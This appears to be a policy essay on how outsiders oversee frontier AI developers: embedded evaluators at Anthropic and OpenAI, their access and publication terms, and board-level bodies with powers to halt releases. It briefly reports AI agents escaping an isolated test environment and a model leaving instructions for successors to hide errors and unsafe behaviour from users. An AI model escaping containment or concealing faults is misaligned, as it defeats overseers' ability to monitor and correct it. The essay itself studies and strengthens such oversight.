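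Confidential advice in clinical trials can therefore be powerful without a veto, partly because a sponsor that ignored a safety warning would have to justify itself to ethics committees and to regulators, who can halt a trial. The advisory committee also works from rules that the sponsor accepted before anyone knew the results. An outside reviewer who first sees an AI developer's safety case a week before release has neither advantage.

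In many clinical trials, the sponsor's own staff don't see the interim results by treatment group, so they can't easily shape the evidence before the committee reads it. An AI developer, by contrast, designs the tests, knows the results and writes the safety case before the reviewer gets involved. A trial's secrecy also normally ends when the trial does, while a redacted safety case may stay redacted indefinitely.

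A committee that monitors a clinical trial can protect the public without publishing the trial's data. In 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen more recent results, told the company and US health officials it was concerned that the figure relied on outdated information. A government institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% later that week. The change was small, but the board was able to take its disagreement with the company to health officials. If reviewers of AI safety cases could similarly go to a regulator, they could report a misleading case without publishing the evidence or asking the developer for permission.

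Even then, people outside would have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. They couldn't read the filter records themselves, and a careless reviewer's approval would look much like a careful one's. A second reviewer would help, but the public would have to trust that one too. Confidentiality therefore shifts much of the argument from whether the model is safe to who chose the reviewer. Anthropic chose METR for the METR reviews of 2025 and early 2026.

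## Do evaluators working inside the companies share control?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let them in during the autumn of 2026. They can see more than earlier outside testers could, and can look for problems that nobody put in a report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety reports, by contrast, it depended on what Anthropic had written down or was willing to tell it. Some embedded evaluators can also publish conclusions that the company dislikes. But the terms made public so far don't give any of them the power to delay or stop a training run, an internal use or a release.

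### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to an early trial of this kind of access. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

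Six days was still short for the amount of material. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and their report, published in August, acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or sounded too confident. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

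OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

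Companies probably had more influence over evaluators through access than through money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing risk, though it takes model access and free usage from the companies. An evaluator like METR loses no income by writing a harsh report, but the company may not let it investigate the next incident.

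### The September promises

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also do this, and spoke of "employee-like access".

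Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". This was a large change for OpenAI, whose published contract excerpts from 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything.

Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. The planned work included model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models act as intended. Anthropic and Faculty had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report, so outsiders could learn little from the announcement about how much influence Faculty would have.

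Evaluators and researchers tried to settle such questions before the companies did. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, and by October the number had passed 200. The signatories asked for five things:

1. Independence. A developer shouldn't own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control.

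2. Several evaluators. Developers should embed more than one organisation, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

3. Openness. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, the nature of their access and the terms they work under. Companies could redact text only for narrow reasons, such as security or privacy, and within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the board without management filtering what they say.

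4. Protection from retaliation. An evaluator who reports something unflattering shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.

5. Access. Evaluators should see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, and be able to talk to employees one to one.

Some signatories work for organisations that do such evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in generous terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics.

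OpenAI published its own list on 22 September, with four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is normal practice in computer security, because publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers. It makes less sense for findings about the company's conduct. If an evaluator discovers that staff skipped a test before a release, attackers have nothing to exploit, and a delay mainly spares the company embarrassment.

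A week later Apollo Research, an evaluator that hoped to do this kind of work, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomes the pledges but warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could keep every promise about access and publication and still ignore what the evaluators told it.

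### GovAI's seven design questions

The most systematic proposal from those weeks is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September. It argues for embedding evaluators inside companies because many of the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, whereas outsiders have mostly tested models from outside the company before deployment. An embedded evaluator can investigate these risks in more depth and change direction after finding something unexpected. The company can also protect its secrets better, because the evaluator works with sensitive material under the company's own security controls.

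Apollo Research gives examples of what outside testing misses, including whether a company's monitors cover every place it uses a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Evaluators can't learn either of these by prompting the finished model.

GovAI organises the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company would notice an AI agent trying to escape from a test environment. The questions would then look something like this:

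1. Scope. Does the evaluator examine only the monitoring software, or also the people who respond to its alerts?

2. Information gathering. Can the evaluator read the alerts, search staff messages and talk to whoever was on call?

3. Duration. A week is long enough to see how the monitor works. It takes months to see whether staff still investigate properly after fifty false alarms.

4. Timing. An evaluator who arrives during training can find the problem while the agent is still learning the behaviour. One who arrives just before release may find only the result.

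5. Terms of engagement. Who picks the evaluator's team, what must its members keep secret, and can the company end the arrangement early?

6. Disclosure. Who gets to read the findings, and who can remove parts of them?

7. Escalation. If the evaluator sees an agent escaping on a Saturday night, whom can it call, and what does that person have to do?

GovAI recommends that developers start the assessments now and cover at least three areas: how they monitor the agents they use internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. The assessments should be continuous, and evaluators should publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and have a clear route for escalating urgent findings.

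That last recommendation matters because quarterly reports can come too late. Suppose an evaluator reports at the end of March and the end of June, and a developer finishes training a model on 10 April and releases it on 1 June. If the evaluator finds a serious flaw in May but can only disclose it in the next report, the public learns about it four weeks after the release.

### The October dispute

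Within a month of the pledges, the companies and the evaluators were arguing over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

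Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

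These replies are narrower than they first appear. Anthropic's does not rule out approval rights over every new evaluator. OpenAI's still allows redactions, and a company that can redact broadly has little need to approve the whole text. For example, an evaluator might write that a monitor missed 40 of 100 staged attacks. If the company removes both numbers, readers learn only that the monitor missed some attacks, which they could have guessed.

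Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In her view, because the companies control that access, the lack of agreed standards gives them leverage over what evaluators report.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The company aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

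Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. It encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the model), though it says it will generally try to share architectural details that matter enough, after internal approval. To prevent leaks, the six work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

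Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Under the terms of METR's review of Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly, according to Reuters. Anthropic has also held early talks about a role in checking its work for Hugging Face, which was harmed by another company's test.

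Reuters quotes METR as saying that its report will describe its scope, access and other limitations.

Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

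A rough calculation supports Krell. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models, it searched about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents. Six people each reading 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days would get through 24,000, or 17% of the total. If each incident appeared in a single transcript and they chose transcripts at random, they would have a 47% chance of missing all four. Software can search much faster, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on AI agents to judge what they find. Access to staff matters so much partly because an employee who remembers an odd alert could save evaluators weeks of searching.

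Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. Krell objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners. METR's staff may have similar access to offices and files, but unlike bank examiners, they don't work for a regulator that can give the company orders.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September, according to ITPro. The initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use and are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases.

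Apollo has the most detailed public terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. OpenAI had previously reported that during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

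Apollo will test four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These resemble the sub-claims of a safety case, except that an outsider can now examine some of the evidence for each. Apollo can see relevant code, datasets, and training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and it can prompt versions of the model saved during training.

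OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for three weeks in March and OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs, provided its agreed access covered them. If it didn't, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

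Attestation has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken, and a rumour in an official-looking report could do unfair damage. But it gives OpenAI some control over facts it might prefer to keep quiet.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not make redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights, meaning the right to say publicly what an evaluator could not see, test or publish, and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

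Letting evaluators describe a gap doesn't fill it, but it makes silence harder to mistake for approval. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused three attestations about the same monitor would have good reason to ask about it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, ideally, access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. The two have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

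Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models are aligned after their initial training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these, so Transluce could find a serious weakness in how OpenAI had tested a similar model and be unable to publish that finding. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

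Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make the models safer, but a company gives up little control by hiring specialists to help its researchers.

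OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally makes people wait before taking a job where they could use what they learned or profit from having been lenient. A dispute process shares control only if someone other than OpenAI can settle the dispute. Under the terms Apollo has described, Apollo's remedy when OpenAI refuses an attestation is to say so publicly.

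GovAI's seven questions show how the pilots compare with what the companies promised and what GovAI recommended.

| Question | September pledges | GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models and safety practices (Anthropic) | At least monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment | Subversion by models (Apollo); one large training run (METR); alignment tests (Transluce); models' internal workings (Goodfire) |
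| Information gathering | Employee-like access | Employee-like access to systems, staff and documents | Selected models and records; for Apollo, employees whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Continuing, according to a former OpenAI researcher | Continuous | Four months (Apollo); six weeks, with about eight more intended (Transluce) |
| Timing | During training, evaluation and deployment | Start now | Mostly during training and internal use |
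| Terms of engagement | The company chooses the evaluator | Not among its headline recommendations | Scope agreed in advance; rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
| Disclosure | Key findings "without editorial control" (Anthropic); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Detailed public reports at least quarterly | Public reports after redaction; Apollo can explain what it could not see or publish |
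| Escalation | None reported | A clear mechanism | A dispute process; no reported power to delay or stop anything |

The four pilots cover alignment fairly well and monitoring in part, but none focuses on the remaining area on GovAI's list, the security controls and permissions of internal agents. This gap is notable because the Hugging Face break-in began when agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them.

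### Is this employee-level access?

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system where staff discuss their work.

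Thezvi's criticism may be the most important. None of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's primary job. An evaluator can find that a model sometimes deceives its users by studying the model, but needs to see how OpenAI's staff made their decisions to find out whether they knew and whether they followed the company's rules.

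An evaluator with ongoing access to alerts and staff messages could have seen the 27 June alert and asked that day about the decision to let the evaluation run. Someone studying only the model would have had no reason to examine that decision.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It added that assessors have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally, and can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

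OpenAI had proposals to draw on, even though the industry hasn't agreed on a standard. The September letter's signatories pointed to AEF-1, a set of terms that METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun to use. OpenAI could have adopted those terms or explained which ones it found unworkable.

A better argument for narrow pilots is that a small team can answer a narrow question properly. Apollo itself had recommended organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Six people with four months to test four claims may produce something more useful than they would with a vague brief to look at everything. Thezvi also credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the pilots a reasonable first step.

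I think the critics are right about the promise. It is hard to call this employee-like access when employees don't normally need the company's approval for each colleague they speak to. But OpenAI may be right about the pilots, since the assessments could still find serious problems. Whether they lead to more will be easier to judge in 2027, when Transluce's second assessment is due and OpenAI and METR may have settled the scope of their broader one.

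### The dismissed researchers

Before announcing the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether they were justified. The three researchers say they worry that OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised the access publicly. Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's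 September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Karl Koch (2026) argues in a Fortune opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he approaches the case from the researchers' side.

The two accounts could both be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a rule fairly while also sharing less than it promised. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI treated the three fairly.

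The effect on evaluators may be similar either way. An engineer who knows about a disabled monitor now has to weigh the risk of losing their job, and if the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can hear the details. METR's October proposal that developers allow private staff interviews would help. So would a written rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, because staff could then be candid without guessing what they're allowed to say.

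### When the company disagrees

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds on 20 May that a developer's monitors miss half of staged attacks, and the developer still wants to release the model on 1 June. The evaluator's options depend on the terms of its agreement with the developer.

An evaluator with METR's terms at Anthropic could raise the problem with staff and publish its conclusion without the company's approval, subject to narrow redactions. An evaluator with Apollo's terms at OpenAI could do much the same if the finding fell within the agreed claims, models and dates, but OpenAI could redact more of the evidence. An evaluator with SecureBio's terms at Anthropic would need approval to publish. Goodfire would mainly report the problem to OpenAI's own researchers. In every case, the developer could still release the model on 1 June.

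On the scale of decision rights from notice to removal, embedded evaluators therefore have access and, at best, the right to publish. They will often hear about a planned release early and can comment informally, but the reported terms don't require the company to wait for their opinion.

This can still give evaluators a good deal of influence. Staff may fix a flaw because a respected person at the next desk showed it to them, and no public report will record that the model was about to be released with it. Publication also has some influence. Boise State Public Radio credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of AI's risks. But a report can affect a release only if people can read it in time. Even if Apollo had started work on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027, and OpenAI is free to release models in the meantime.

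OpenAI wants evaluators to wait to publish problems until it has had time to fix them, but its rules don't commit it to hold back the affected model in the meantime. Under a fairer rule, a developer that asked for 30 days to fix a flaw couldn't release the model or put it to new internal uses during those 30 days. The evaluator would then have limited power to delay deployment, and the developer could end the delay at any time by letting the evaluator publish.

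Giving evaluators the right to go directly to the board would be another modest step. OpenAI's board can already reverse a deployment decision, and the September letter asks companies to let evaluators speak to boards promptly and without a filter. The evaluator still couldn't stop the release on 1 June itself, but by 21 May it could present its evidence to the board, which could stop it.

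## Can outsiders hold a seat or a veto in company governance?

When an evaluator takes bad news to a company's board, whether the directors act on it depends partly on who chose them and who can dismiss them. In most companies shareholders do both, which gives directors a strong reason to care about profit. A few companies have given a separate body some of this power, or the power to overrule management. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects directors, OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation with a safety committee, and Meta has an Oversight Board that rules on individual posts.

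| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic, whose board chose the first five | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Trustees of a separate trust; Meta helped to choose the first members |
| Who can remove them | Not public; terms last one year | The foundation's board | The trustees, for misconduct but not for a ruling |
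| What they can block | Nothing directly; they elect and remove directors | The release of a model | Meta's decision about a particular post or account |
| What they see | Anthropic's Risk Reports and advance notice of some major changes | Through the chair, what the company's directors see | What Meta provides about the case |
| Who can change the rules | Usually the Trust with the board or shareholders; a large enough majority of shareholders can act without the Trust | The foundation and the company, with notice to Delaware's attorney general | Meta, the board and the trustees together |
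| Known use | Elected several directors; no known removal | No publicly known stop | Many rulings against Meta |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of such a company can put safety ahead of profit, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company created the Trust in 2023 to give directors someone else to answer to. The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can elect and remove some of the directors through a special class of stock that the Trust holds.

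The Trust started with one of five board seats and was due to get three over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, which by then had seven seats. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority.

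This majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the Trust, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

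Even with a full set of directors, the Trust can't order anyone to hold back a model. Suppose the trustees decide on 20 May that a release planned for 1 June is too dangerous. They would have to persuade their directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace the ones who refused, and then the directors would have to win a vote before 1 June. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully instead of trying to be first to market, and never expected the Trust to intervene in daily decisions.

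The Trust is also not fully separate from the company. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when the national security expert Richard Fontaine became a trustee.

Shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic says it allows this because the Trust is an experiment and few people get such things right the first time. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but when loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the figure nor the agreement that governs the Trust. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might commit the Trust to appoint directors in particular ways. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many votes it would take to abolish the Trust, or how freely the Trust could choose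 directors.

### What going public would change

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), required for selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The proposed structure would give a new company run by Anthropic's seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A majority of the seven would decide how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

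The Trust would elect three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, would elect three. The Trust would nominate the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that this director also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stock exchange rules would usually require the committee's members to be independent directors, but they exempt companies whose boards are controlled by another party, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust.

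In a dispute, the Trust could count on choosing only three directors, but it would need four votes for a majority. The directors it chose might also disagree with it, since they have to use their own judgment. If the nominating committee rejected every candidate for the seventh seat, the board could split three to three. The chief executive would then decide, if the current tie-break rule still applies after the company goes public.

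In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic has also set up a board committee on safety and risk, with Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell as its first members.

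There is a reasonable case for the plan, because investors who paid for fast growth may dislike a costly delay, and founders with a voting majority can ignore them. But the founders are insiders, so the plan protects Anthropic's safety decisions from shareholders without giving outsiders much more power over those decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

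### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI has gone further, at least formally. It began as a nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation still controls the company that develops and sells its models. Before OpenAI could turn that company into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general published her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

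Under these terms, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, directors balance the two.

The agreements also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards and halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Delaware's statement therefore supports Not For Private Gain's reading of the committee's powers. In the imagined case, the committee could meet on 31 May and stop the release the next day without replacing any directors.

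How much this helps outsiders depends on the committee's independence. Its first chair under the agreements, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its members. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least one more of its directors was also not on the company's board. The others may serve on both. A director could therefore vote on the committee to halt a release and also have to deal with the lost revenue as a member of the company's board. The foundation's board chooses the committee, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was on that board when the agreements took effect.

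The foundation's board also fills its own vacancies, so the public has no vote on who holds this power. The attorneys general provide some outside pressure. Delaware's must get advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, which would give her time to object or go to court before the company weakened the committee.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to wait until safeguards were ready, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing public shows that the committee ordered either step. If Kolter published a yearly count of the releases the committee had reviewed, changed and halted, outsiders would know how often it intervened without seeing any confidential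 evidence.

The clearest wording in the agreements covers releases, not cases such as the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, but the agreements are less explicit about its right to halt a training run or an internal test.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because outsiders have used its powers often. Since 2020 it has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its charter requires Meta to carry out each ruling unless that would break the law. The board picks its cases from a huge number of appeals, so Meta doesn't control the whole agenda.

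In 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that an indefinite suspension was improper, because the company's rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. The board has ruled against the company many times since, so a company can evidently tolerate outsiders having the final say on some decisions.

Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company only on individual cases. When the board recommends a change to general policies, Meta has to respond publicly but can refuse. In January 2025 Meta loosened several content rules and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Three months later the board criticised Meta for acting hastily, but couldn't reverse the decision.

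A frontier AI body modeled on Meta's Oversight Board could easily end up with power over only small matters. It might rule that a chatbot was wrong to refuse a question while the developer alone decided whether to train the next model. Meta's board also usually acts after the event, which would be too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### Employees on the board

Employees could hold a seat too. A venture capitalist who invests in AI argues in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that researchers have unusual influence because few people can build a frontier model and laboratories can't do without them. He suggests they press for an elected board representative or a works council, a body of staff representatives that advises executives. Researchers know the technology well and may spot risks before their managers do.

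A board seat does not in itself carry a veto. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties. An elected director at an AI company would mainly gain information and the right to argue. That could still matter, because management would find it harder to dismiss an elected director than an ordinary researcher who raises a concern.

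Employees don't always favour caution either. Many own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff's threat to leave helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. According to thezvi, Anthropic's plan would give employees other than the founders a special class of share with votes on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This could reduce the conflict of interest, but those votes could also help the founders overrule the Trust.

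### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Outsiders with a seat or a veto often have to rely on the company's own safety policy to decide when to use it, and the company can usually change that policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0 dropped this promise in February 2026, and Anthropic now makes no commitment to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

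Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Less careful companies would continue and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument is serious, and leaving in place a promise that Anthropic no longer intended to keep would have misled everyone who relied on it.

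But the promise mattered most in the situation where Anthropic has now withdrawn it. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so if every developer adopted the same condition, they might never have to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and reasons. Anthropic did explain its reasons for this change.

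Nobody outside the company could have prevented the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust, but did not need the Trust's consent. The Trust's directors also did not become a majority of the board until April.

Anthropic has held the same position since. In its October filing, it supports slowing AI development across the industry but does not offer to slow down alone, according to thezvi. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its AI research. Any arrangement that lets an outsider stop a developer has to address this fear of losing to rivals.

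### A contract with a right to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory start by publishing a governance map, which would be much less demanding than a stop. The map would list who holds each power over safety, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override.

For OpenAI, the entry for releasing a model might read: the chief executive decides, the foundation's safety committee can halt it, and the company's board can reverse the decision. The entry for starting a training run would list no outsider with a clear right to stop it. Publishing these entries wouldn't reveal trade secrets or slow anything down. It would help people who want to know whom to pressure, though the researchers admit this is also a security risk.

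The next step is a contract between the laboratory and an independent supervisor who works inside it. Several outsiders can already look around inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but this one could also halt a short, published list of actions:

1. Starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power.

2. Releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

3. Letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment.

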